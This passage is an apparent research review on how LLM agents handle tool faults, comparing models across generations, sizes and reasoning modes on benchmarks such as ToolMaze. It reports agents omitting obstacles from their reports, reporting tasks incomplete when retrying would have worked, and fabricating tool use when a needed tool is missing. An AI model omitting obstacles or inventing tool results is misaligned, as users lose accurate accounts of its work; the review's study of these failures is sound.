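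The main study compares GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, both released in April 2025. None of these OpenAI models is a reasoning model. The test conditions include clean runs, rate limits of one and five seconds, a fake verification result that reports success when no check has run, server errors on the first three attempts to change anything, and the loss of a permission halfway through, which makes the task impossible. If an agent tries to stop with something missing, the software can send it feedback and give it one more turn. The neutral version of this feedback invites the agent to continue without saying what is wrong.

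Gupta scores the runs in two ways. A correct final state requires the right issue and report, with everything else left intact. Full success also requires the reads, a genuine verification and a valid closing message. The results below are for runs with neutral feedback, and the ratio of full success in faulted runs to full success in clean runs is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Full success | Full success in clean runs | Correct final state | Ratio |
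|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.7% | 36 of 36 | 66.7% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.1% | 27 of 36 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 17 of 32 | 66.3% | 0.56 |

GPT-4.1, the newest and largest of the three models, achieved full success about half as often as the oldest, but recovery explains almost none of the gap. GPT-4.1 reached the correct final state in all 32 of its observed clean runs, but in 15 of them it skipped the required reads and the verification and didn't give a valid closing message. One omission tends to cause the others, because the verification tool rejects a run with missing reads and the closing message is valid only after verification. The model may have skipped the files because the prompt already contained everything it had to write, though the experiment doesn't test this.

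When only the final state counts, the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 shrinks from 32 points to less than one. On full success, all three models also lost about the same share of their clean performance to the faults. The headline figures therefore don't show that newer models recover worse, but the models do differ in a way that the extra turn hides.

In an earlier experiment on six related tasks, the baseline software waited for a rate limit to pass but did not resend the rejected request, so the agent had to do that. Over the two rate-limit conditions, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 25 of 48 runs, GPT-4.1 mini in 41 and GPT-4.1 in 44. All three models reached it in every clean run. Since the two mini models belong to the same product tier, the rise from 25 to 41 is fairly good evidence that recovery improved between July 2024 and April 2025 without reasoning training.

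Adding one automatic retry to the software removed the difference. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 then reached the correct state in all 48 runs, and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 47, with the outcome of the remaining run unknown. Developers and researchers who already use sensible retry rules in their agent software or test harnesses would hardly notice this generation's improvement.

The forged verification is a silent fault, and its effect across models is less consistent. With the baseline software, GPT-4o mini achieved full success in 22 of 24 clean runs but in only one of 24 with a forgery. GPT-4.1 mini dropped only from 18 to 16, while the larger GPT-4.1 dropped from 18 to 9. GPT-4.1 mini's small drop doesn't show that it was checking its work, because an agent that happened to run the verification tool twice might do as well without suspecting anything. With the neutral extra turn, the three models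 recovered to 23, 19 and 19 respectively. The message in that turn didn't mention the forgery, but receiving it signalled to the agent that its attempt to finish had not been accepted.

### What the newest models add

Gupta later ran GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on the same grid of tasks as the main study. In the earlier experiment, neither GPT-4o mini nor GPT-4.1 mini ever reached the correct state after a burst of server errors, in 96 runs each under four kinds of support, and GPT-4.1 did so seven times. GPT-6.1 Sol recovered from bursts much more often. It must have fully succeeded in at least 17 of the 36 planned burst runs with neutral feedback, because there were 17 cases in which it succeeded with neutral feedback but failed with more detailed guidance.

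This is a clear advance, even allowing for the two experiments' different resource limits. But the burst ends after the server rejects three attempted changes, so an agent can get through it by continuing to try or by working on another part of the task and coming back. Extra exploration would explain the result at least as well as self-verification would.

GPT-6.1 Sol recovered better than GPT-4o mini, but the detailed guidance lowered full success for both, by 7.9 and 8.3 percentage points respectively. This guidance listed the unfinished steps and ended, "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." GPT-4o mini lost 20 runs this way, all after a rate limit. In each, it made no further tool calls and reported that it could not finish, although waiting and trying again would have worked. The guidance may have led GPT-6.1 Sol to stop early too, since all its losses came in server-error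 bursts that would have cleared.

In later experiments, Gupta revised the recovery software and compared GPT-4o mini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on three familiar tasks. The faults now included requests that never reached GitLab and, as in UndoBench, lost acknowledgements. Gupta planned 96 runs per model with each kind of support, of which 84 could be completed. With the software's automatic recovery alone, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the correct final state in all 84 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 and GPT-4o mini in 67. The outcome of one other GPT-6.1 Sol run is unknown.

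The newest models completed every observed case that could be completed. GPT-4o mini improved to 72 with a neutral extra turn, and to 82 when the software reported what had been executed and what to do next. A plausible interpretation is that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 can infer what the older model must be given. The experiment can't establish this because it supplied the information and the advice together.

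These results are limited as evidence about model generations. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the comparison mixes age with size. The models ran with different settings, Gupta collected the Claude runs earlier, and he warns against treating the results as a controlled ranking. The software also blocks duplicate changes, and similar protection greatly raised recovery in UndoBench. Two models completed everything, so the results again hit a ceiling, this time on three tasks. We can be fairly confident that recent flagship models handle transient faults well when the surrounding software is good, but it is much less clear how they compare with each other or how they would do without that software.

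### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

Under all of these scores, an agent gets credit for finishing the task but not for correctly reporting that it has become impossible. Gupta counts the runs with the revoked permission as failures whatever the agent does, though he notes that stopping and reporting may be the right response. His automatic check tests only whether the agent acknowledged some problem, not whether it disclosed the problem adequately.

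Models may not be getting better at reporting obstacles, even as other parts of recovery improve. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told that a file is missing has no reason to look for it, so the omission in effect turns an explicit fault into a silent one. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

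## Larger models under the same faults

Comparisons between model generations mix the effect of size with everything else that changed between releases. ToolMaze, which Zhu and colleagues published in June 2026, tests size more directly. It gives the same prepared faults to nine recent models, including six open-weight models of known size. They conclude that recovery improves much more slowly with size than ordinary competence does. This is partly right, but the result depends a lot on how they average their scores.

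### Task graphs, faults and scoring

A ToolMaze task is a graph of tool calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues built 270 simulated tools modelled on real services, then had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro assemble them into 400 tasks, 100 at each of four levels. A first-level task is a single chain of five to seven calls with no substitute tools. In a second-level task, another tool or short series of tools can replace one step. In a third-level task, one whole sequence of tools can replace another. Fourth-level tasks combine several of these choices and average 11 calls and six valid routes.

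Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four faults, which are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. Transient faults affect only the first call to a tool, and permanent ones affect every call. If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects only the one the agent tries first.

A language model wrote the corrupted results for ToolMaze's silent faults. It was told to write errors that common sense or basic logic should be enough to expose. Examples include a negative price, a confirmed booking with no booking number, and Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing. If the model followed these instructions, the agent always had the evidence it needed to notice the fault. ToolMaze therefore tests the easier kind of silent fault, which makes the low scores more worrying.

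One third-level task involves a weather alert, and the agent can complete it through more than one sequence of tools. If it starts with get_weatherapi_alert_card_native and gets an error, it should retry when the fault is transient and switch to another sequence when the tool is permanently unavailable. If the tool instead returns corrupted weather data, the agent first has to notice the corruption. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the successful agent spots the inconsistency, retries and gets clean data, while the unsuccessful one passes the bad data to the next tool. If the retry also returns corrupted data, the agent needs to switch sequences.

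A first-level task has no other branch, so the correct response to a permanent fault is to stop and report it. Agents that notice the fault don't always do this. In a task with a permanently corrupted date converter, one agent recognised that the data was wrong but called the next tool anyway.

The recovery measure counts all three correct responses (retrying, rerouting and stopping):

recovery rate = runs in which the agent handled the fault correctly / runs in which it met the fault

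Unlike the conditional recovery rate, this measure does not require the agent to have passed the clean version of the task. It also counts a recovery when the agent later fails the task. Zhu and colleagues report task success separately.

### Frontier models with and without a warning

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed under a standard prompt that doesn't mention tool failures. The GPT-4o row comes from *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used ToolMaze to test a method for training agents on changing environments.

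| Model | Clean | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 | 27.00 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30.00 | 6.75 | 9.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.00 | 67.25 | 26.75 | 16.75 | 14.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 | 34.75 | 12.00 | 9.75 |
| GPT-4o | 59.25 | 47.00 | 33.50 | 9.25 | 11.50 |

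Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest clean score and the lowest score on both silent faults. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averages 25.31 per cent across the four faults, ahead of Claude's 21.94 and just behind Gemini's 26.38. At face value, two years of development improved clean performance but did little for recovery.

However, success rose when Zhu and colleagues repeated the faulted tasks with a prompt warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data. The prompt also tells the agent to check that values are present and reasonable, mentions that other combinations of tools may work, and says to stop and report if a step is impossible. Under silent transient faults, success rose from 5.75 to 27.75 per cent for Claude and from 6.75 to 43.25 per cent for Gemini. GPT-5.5 rose from 14.00 to 31.25 per cent under silent permanent faults, and from 31.19 to 43.56 per cent on average across all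 four fault types.

With the warning in its prompt, Claude also went from 49.00 to 75.50 per cent under explicit transient faults, almost its clean score. A few lines of prompt are unlikely to have taught it to retry, so the low score without them mostly reflects its default behaviour. Yang and colleagues report no GPT-4o runs with the warning, so we can't tell whether the older model has as much unused ability.

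Some of the gain comes from allowing the agent to stop. The standard prompt instructs the agent to complete every part of the task and contains nothing about giving up. On first-level tasks with permanent faults, where giving up is the only correct response, the warning raised Gemini's success rate from 9 to 60 per cent when the fault was explicit and from 5 to 54 per cent when it was silent. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) similarly caution in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that passing under a permanent fault in their own ToolMaze runs meant that the model had stopped rather than completed the task.

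Silent faults remained much harder to recover from even with the warning. Averaged over the nine models, the recovery rate was 37.15 percentage points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones. The gap was 53.75 points for transient faults and 20.54 for permanent ones. The gap for permanent faults was smaller largely because agents recovered from only 38.12 per cent of explicit permanent faults, compared with 81.44 per cent of explicit transient ones.

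Zhu and colleagues also compute a recovery cost, which is 0 for the shortest possible recovery and 1 for any failed run, however few calls the agent made. The average therefore mostly reflects how often runs fail, though Zhu and colleagues interpret the high values under silent faults as a sign that agents waste many calls.

At the first level, the published rates imply that Gemini, when given the warning, met the silent transient fault in 90 of 100 tasks and completed 41 of those. The 49 failures account for 49 of the 51.2 points on the cost measure. The remaining two points or so, spread over the 41 successes, mean that only about 5 per cent of the calls in a successful recovery were unnecessary. This looks more like self-verification than extra exploration, at least when the prompt tells the agent what to look for. However, the fault-free runs used the standard prompt, so ToolMaze doesn't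 show how many false alarms the warning would cause.

### The scaling fit

For the six open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues fit a straight line to each score against the logarithm of model size:

score = a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

Based on the slope b, a tenfold increase in parameters goes with 17.85 more points of clean success but only 4.88 more points of recovery rate, a ratio of 3.66. The paper infers that recovery is a distinct ability that does not emerge as a by-product of scaling and may need its own training.

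Six models are few for such a fit, and these come from four developers, so training varies along with size. The set contains one pair from the same release, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues ran the clean tasks twice, and the smaller model averaged 39.75 per cent and the larger 43.25, a gain of 3.5 points where the fitted line predicts about 19. Average recovery across the four faults rose by 3.2 points with the warning and 0.1 without it. Much of the steepness in the fitted line for clean success comes from the gap between the Qwen models and two large models from other developers, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

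Even the Qwen scores may be misleading. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 with only 9 billion parameters completed 64.75 per cent of the clean tasks, far more than the 397-billion-parameter version completed in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The published recovery rates also imply that both of the larger Qwen3.5 models reached the fault in only about 60 of the 100 second-level tasks, compared with about 94 for Claude, so something seems to have gone wrong for the Qwen agents before the fault.

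A flaw in the test software might explain the Qwen results, but nobody has tested this. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a reply contains several tool calls, ToolMaze runs only the first but stores the whole reply, so the model later sees the other calls as if they had run. The program that runs the model can matter just as much. Woo and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B passed 24 per cent of fault-free ToolMaze runs on one such program and 82 per cent on another.

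Total parameters are also a questionable measure of size. The 397-billion model uses only about 17 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3.6-27B, another of the six, uses all 27 billion. The fit treats the first model as about 15 times larger, although it does less computation per step. Under the standard prompt, their clean scores were 42.00 and 42.25 per cent respectively.

The most important problem is that the recovery score gives equal weight to explicit and silent faults. Without the warning, all six models recovered from only about 5 to 12 per cent of the silent ones. If recovery from explicit faults grew as fast as clean success and recovery from silent faults did not grow, the average would grow only half as fast as clean success.

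Something close to this happens in the smaller Qwen3.5 models that Yang and colleagues tested before any extra training. These runs used one model family and one set of test software.

| Parameters | Clean success | Recovery, explicit transient | Recovery, explicit permanent | Recovery, silent transient | Recovery, silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.50% | 46.70% | 12.10% | 12.08% | 5.00% |
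| 4 billion | 57.25% | 64.68% | 22.49% | 12.13% | 6.74% |
| 9 billion | 64.75% | 69.06% | 30.13% | 8.76% | 11.39% |

From the smallest model to the largest, clean success rose by 22 points. Recovery rose by 22 points for explicit transient faults and 18 for explicit permanent ones, but it fell by 3 points for silent transient faults and rose by only 6 for silent permanent ones. Average recovery across the four fault types rose by 11 points, half as much as clean success. Silent faults account for nearly all of that gap.

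Recovery therefore lags behind competence here for silent faults, but barely for explicit ones. All three models are small and none received the warning, so the pattern may not continue at larger sizes. Training can also have an effect similar to that of increasing model size. After Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 2,095 successful runs in changing environments, its average success under faults rose from 21.25 to 25.38 per cent, close to the 26.38 per cent achieved by the 9-billion-parameter model without this training. Differences in training between developers could easily produce gaps this large.

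### Other comparisons within a family

The remaining studies are less favourable to scale, though none is decisive. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang and colleagues disabled functions for two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5. They found that larger models generally answered more questions correctly but were no more resilient to the fault. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3.5 results, where recovery from explicit permanent faults more than doubled. One possible reason is that the agents in Wang's study had to find a substitute among 4,450 functions, which is harder than choosing from the tools listed for a ToolMaze task. Other weaknesses also affect the comparison between sizes, as one mid-sized Qwen model scored below a smaller one because it ignored instructions about the format of its answers.

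*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model. The researchers based their mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 open-source tool repositories, so 91 per cent were permanent and 71 per cent were explicit errors. A judge model scored the agents' work on 25 tasks. Faults lowered the average score from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, and the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one.

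The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is a stronger claim than this result supports. The estimated difference in the share of the clean score that each model kept was −0.009, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible. The two models also scored about the same on completed clean runs, 8.13 for the smaller and 8.37 for the larger. Because the larger model was little more competent on these tasks, the comparison can't show that recovery lags behind competence. The larger model finished fewer faulted runs, 91.1 per cent against 95.6, but it met more faults per run, and nearly all of its unfinished runs hit the time limit.

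*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested recovery from silent faults on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, using a cheaper and a more capable model from each of two families. The prompt told the agents to inspect unexpected outputs. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 14 tasks and V4 Pro 13, while Qwen 3.7 Plus completed 3 and Qwen 3.7 Max 5, and these scores are too low to show much about the effect of model size.

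Panthi and Abdelfattah then added a monitor that flags a suspicious result and lists tools the agent could use instead. The DeepSeek scores rose to 27 and 23, and the Qwen scores to 15 and 25. The stronger Qwen model gained more than the weaker one, but the stronger DeepSeek model gained less. In a separate test on the DeepSeek models, a warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning. Zhu and colleagues attribute failures under silent faults to excessive trust in corrupted outputs. Excessive trust can't be the whole explanation if agents that receive a warning still need to be told which other tools they could use.

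Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, likewise report that larger models were not significantly better at reasoning about tool calls when errors appeared in the process. (UndoBench's comparison of 8-billion and 3-billion models is too imprecise to add much, and self-conditioning, which greater size does not remove, concerns the agent's own mistakes.)

How the software reports an error can matter at least as much as the model's size. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the conversation and, where their rules recognised the type of error, added a message that repeated the error and told the model what to do next. For a transient fault, the message said that retrying should work. On ToolMaze's explicit transient faults, this raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 3 to 43 per cent. Increasing Qwen3.5 from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters raised its success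 rate on the same type of fault from 24.50 to 56.50 per cent. The two experiments used different models and software, so the gains can't be compared exactly, but adding a single message had an effect of the same order as making the model more than four times larger.

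## Reasoning models compared with instruct models of the same family

Comparing generations or sizes can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, and the reasoning group in the Princeton data also included much newer models. Comparing a reasoning model with an instruct model from the same family avoids much of this problem. Both models face the same tasks and the same faults, so features they share, such as their size and most of their pretraining, can't explain a difference between them.

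The effect that a comparison measures depends on how the developer built the models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are separate models with a common base, so comparing them tests all of their later training, not only the reasoning part. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a single model that can run with or without extended thinking. Comparing its two modes tests the effect of thinking during a task, but both modes share the effects of reasoning training. If that training had taught the model not to rely on suspicious values, even without extended thinking, the two modes would show no difference.

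The surrounding software can also affect a reasoning model and its instruct counterpart differently. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract facts from datasheets, Qwen3.6-27B sometimes planned a tool call in its thinking and then ended its turn without sending it. This happened because of how the serving software handled thinking mode, and 23 per cent of attempts ended in an error. In a fault study, this could easily look like the agent giving up.

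### Three pairs and four faults

Kraishan compared three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates services such as file systems, share trading, travel booking and vehicle controls. These services run as ordinary programs that maintain their own state. In a typical task, the user makes five requests in turn, and the agent works on each until it replies without calling a tool.

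Each model attempted every task twice without a fault and twice with each of the four faults (a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a corrupted result), making 240 runs per model. Another 480 runs of the Claude pair with an extra line in the prompt brought the total to 1,920. Half of the faults occurred by the third tool call. In more than a quarter of the runs assigned a missing tool or renamed parameter, the agent never called the affected tool after the fault was due, so no fault occurred. Kraishan excluded these runs and analysed the remaining 1,694.

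Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an explicit fault and 58.8 per cent of runs with a silent one. The rates for the three explicit faults differed by no more than half a percentage point, although the faults need different remedies, so the agents seem to have been responding to the presence of an error message.

The judge model recorded agents reacting as if something was wrong in 58.8 per cent of silent-fault cases, but also in 26.8 per cent of clean runs, where the call had succeeded. If false alarms are equally common when a value is wrong, some of the apparent detections are coincidental. Correcting for these gives (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), so agents detected about 44 per cent of the silent faults. The same correction gives 88 per cent for explicit faults.

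Kraishan then matched the members of each pair by task, fault and repetition, which produced 450 comparisons. Reasoning models detected the fault 9.3 percentage points less often than instruct models and changed plan 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, but this difference is not statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher.

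| Pair | Noticed: reasoning / instruct | Changed plan: reasoning / instruct | Recovered: reasoning / instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen3 | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

In all three families, the reasoning model noticed the fault less often and changed its plan more often than the instruct model, but Qwen3 contributes most of the effect. The percentages imply 161 comparisons for Claude, 126 for DeepSeek and 163 for Qwen3. Qwen3 accounts for 27 of the 42 fewer runs in which the fault was noticed and 29 of the 47 additional changes of plan. Without Qwen3, the differences shrink to −5.2 percentage points for noticing and +6.3 for replanning. Qwen3 is also the only family in which both differences are statistically significant. Claude's lower rate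 of noticing is significant in the matched comparisons but not when Kraishan analyses all of Claude's faulted runs.

In the extra runs, the prompt instructed the Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. Noticing rose by only 0.6 points without thinking and 2.5 points with it. The warning in ToolMaze raised success far more than this instruction did, perhaps because the warning stated that tools might return bad data and that stopping was allowed.

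### What the recovery score can detect

A faulted run counts as a recovery only if it matches the same model's clean run in every recorded field of the simulated services. Comparing each model with itself avoids penalising weak models for tasks they can't do even without faults. But if the clean run ended in a mistake, the faulted run has to repeat that mistake to count as a recovery.

A more serious problem is that two runs without a fault agree only 63.3 per cent of the time, so a harmless fault would still produce a "recovery rate" of about 63 per cent. Recovery was close to that figure after a timeout (59.6 per cent), a renamed parameter (59.2 per cent) and a corrupted result (60.4 per cent). Only the missing tool clearly did damage, reducing recovery to 39.9 per cent. The other three faults left very little damage for reasoning to repair.

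The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 reveals almost nothing about whether reasoning helps recovery. Both models reached the reference state in only 41.7 per cent of runs without a fault. After a fault, R1 reached it in 38.9 per cent of runs and V3 in 42.1 per cent, and they could hardly have scored higher however well they handled faults. The same is true of the thinking version of Qwen3, which scored 41.7 per cent without a fault and 44.2 per cent after one. The Claude Haiku 4.5 pair had more room to show a difference, since the version without thinking reached the reference state in 84.4 per cent of runs without a fault, but the pair's recovery rates were within two points of each other.

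Random variation also makes real effects look smaller. If a fault ruins one run in ten, measured recovery would fall by about 6 points rather than 10 for a model whose clean runs agree 63.3 per cent of the time, and by about 4 points for one whose runs agree 41.7 per cent of the time. The upper end of Kraishan's interval, 4.5 points in favour of reasoning models, could therefore reflect a true advantage of 7 points or more.

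Woo and colleagues provide separate evidence that the score is insensitive. They ran open-weight models on Kraishan's 24 tasks with the error guidance they had tested on ToolMaze. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this guidance raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks, it changed agreement with the reference state by −1.1 and +0.5 points, respectively. Even guidance based on the exact fault injected made no measurable difference. The runs were deterministic, so random variation doesn't explain the result. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change where a long task ends.

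The score is least informative for silent faults. Kraishan's software changes the value the agent reads but leaves the service untouched. If it corrupts a fuel reading and the agent passes the wrong figure on to the driver, the simulated car is still in the right state and the run can count as a recovery. This may be why the overall recovery rate was almost the same whether agents noticed the fault (55.6 per cent) or not (55.7 per cent). Within each type of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery, but the association weakened once Kraishan also controlled for the model.

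### Noticing a fault without mentioning it

The lower rate of noticing among reasoning models could be partly an artefact, because the judge relies on what the agent writes after the tool result. An agent that recognises a fault and silently works around it counts as having missed it. Reasoning models may have less need to comment on a result if they have already considered it in their thinking. The judge agreed with Kraishan's coding in 85.9 per cent of 92 runs, but both relied on visible text, so their agreement doesn't address this problem.

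Qwen3's results are consistent with this. In its 163 runs, the thinking version changed plan in 151 but mentioned the fault in only 110, so in at least 41 runs it changed plan without mentioning the fault. The instruct version mentioned the fault more often than it changed plan.

A change of plan is not good evidence of unspoken noticing either, because an agent that suspects nothing after a corrupted result will usually proceed to the next step of the task, and Kraishan counts this as a change of plan. A model that writes little between calls and moves on quickly could therefore score low on noticing and high on replanning without being less observant or more adaptable. Kraishan thinks that thinking helps models generate another course of action more than it helps them check a value. That may be right, but the simpler explanation, that the models write less and move on sooner, also fits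 both differences. Kraishan has released the full trajectories, so other researchers could test the simpler explanation by comparing the pairs separately for each fault.

Even a genuine change of plan does not guarantee recovery. Wang and colleagues examined failed runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and found that agents typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

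Asking a model directly is a better way to measure whether it notices faults it doesn't mention. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents factual questions and a search tool that could start returning irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent to say in one word whether the result was useful or useless. The original agent never saw this question, so it could not affect the run. The models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely stated a judgement in its own text, called results from a failing tool useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Counting only the faults that agents mention can therefore greatly underestimate how often they notice them, at least when the fault is this obvious.

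The agents mostly failed to act on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7 per cent of questions. Stopping would often have helped. When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it got 114 of 284 questions right, but it had answered only one without being forced.

Thinking made Qwen3-32B much more likely to answer from memory when its search tool failed, but didn't make the decision to stop searching depend on the evidence. When the tool failed permanently, the model answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions with thinking on and 11 per cent with it off. When the tool was due to recover after two failures, the thinking version still answered before seeing any real results on 47 per cent of questions. At the same point in a run, it was about equally likely to stop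 whether all its results had been useless or an earlier one had been useful, though this estimate is imprecise.

This partly matches Kraishan's split, since thinking changed what the agent did without making it more responsive to what it had observed. It does not support the idea that reasoning models notice less, because every model recognised these faults easily. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests for false statements about controlled environments with no injected tool faults, provides some indirect evidence against that idea. Thinking reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors about what it had observed from 2.8 to 1.1 per cent, but increased its errors about cause and effect from 19.7 to 24.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern.

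Flagship models from 2026 also have trouble recovering from errors they notice. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on e-commerce tasks, but didn't compare reasoning and instruct versions. Each agent took over a partly completed task that contained one plausible but wrong value, and could get the right value by calling the original tool again. Agents identified the problem and took some related action in only 21 to 34 per cent of runs. In those runs, they succeeded 65.5 per cent of the time when they called the original tool again and 38.7 per cent when they didn't. The agents chose whether to make that call, so some of the gap may be because they made it more often in easier cases.

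A third of the agents that noticed the problem and called the tool again still failed. In one run, the agent worked out the correct times of a broadcast but then changed its interpretation of which part of the broadcast the question was about. When instructed to assess every tool result before using it, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors, but its success rate didn't rise. The weakness here is in using the corrected evidence, a stage that Kraishan's three measures don't measure separately.

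### Larger thinking budgets and newer pairs

Kraishan's design left reasoning models little room to benefit from working longer. It capped thinking at 2,048 tokens and each run at 15 tool calls. About 27 per cent of all runs reached the tool-call limit, as did 23 per cent of the runs without a fault. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote a tool call as plain text in 1.8 turns per run on average, and the software never carried out these calls, so the DeepSeek comparison partly tests how well R1 fits the interface.

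Panthi and Abdelfattah tested a thinking budget four times as large on two 2026 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. They used the same 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults that they had used to test their monitor. Both models could run with thinking off or with up to 8,192 thinking tokens.

| Model | Completed, thinking off | Completed, thinking on | With a monitor, thinking off | With a monitor, thinking on |
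|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 27 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 14 of 80 | 23 of 80 | 30 of 80 |

Without the monitor, the two models together completed 27 of 160 tasks both with and without thinking. This is better evidence than Kraishan's recovery score that thinking alone doesn't fix silent faults, because the runs had plenty of room for improvement and the test required completing the whole task. Thinking may have helped V4 Pro when the monitor was running, but the gain is only seven tasks and V4 Flash shows no sign of it. Panthi and Abdelfattah measured only completion in this comparison, so it can't show whether thinking affected noticing faults differently from acting on them.

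*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) has the widest set of pairs, with thinking and non-thinking versions of eight model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Wang, Chen and colleagues added faults such as failed calls, missing data and false information to the tool results in τ²-bench and VitaBench, two benchmarks of simulated customer service and everyday tasks, and to a set of search questions. The table gives the average share of their fault-free score that the eight pairs kept under these faults, calculated from the published scores.

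| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Pairs that kept more with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.63 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| VitaBench | 0.73 | 0.75 | 5 of 8 |
| Search questions | 0.79 | 0.79 | 5 of 8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and report that thinking models as a group were less robust in most scenarios. Their groups contain different models, however, and within the pairs thinking seems to help slightly or make no difference. Several of the differences between pairs are small enough to come from rounding. (On ToolBench-X, a thinking Qwen model had a similarly modest advantage of 4.7 points.)

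Even on τ²-bench, most of the benefit of thinking under faults came from better general task performance. Across the eight pairs, thinking raised the average score from 0.62 to 0.69 without faults and from 0.39 to 0.47 with them. If the thinking versions had kept the same share of their fault-free score as the non-thinking versions, they would have scored 0.44 under faults. So about three-fifths of the gain under faults reflects better ordinary performance, and the rest reflects losing less to the faults. These scores combine explicit and silent faults and don't measure whether the agent noticed either kind.

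### Training with and without a thinking step

These comparisons all use finished models or modes. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training in *The Reasoning Trap*. They used reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with identical data, rewards and settings. One version had to write out its thinking before acting, and the other had to act directly.

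They then tested both on 296 requests that needed a tool the agent didn't have, such as a question about the current time in a particular village. The agent had no tools in one condition and only an irrelevant one in the other. The right response was to say that the request was impossible with the tools available. A permanent fault can also require an agent to stop and say it can't continue, although here nothing broke during the run.

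| Model | Invented or misused a tool, no tools available | Invented or misused a tool, irrelevant tool available | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training with a thinking step made the model much better at its tasks but much worse at reporting that it lacked a tool. Its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by less than three points, so a general loss of that ability doesn't explain the worse reporting. Training on school maths problems, with no tools involved, also increased fabrication.

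Yin and colleagues did not compare the two versions at equal scores on the training task, and the version trained to think first had learned far more from its training, so some of the difference may come from how far each model had moved from its starting point. The effect was also much smaller when they switched thinking on in finished Qwen3 models. With no tools available, the rate rose from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1 to 8.8 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model. With an irrelevant tool available, it rose from 36.2 to 56.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 46.6 to 50.7 per cent for the larger one. The jump to 90 per cent may therefore be due more to this training method than to thinking in general.

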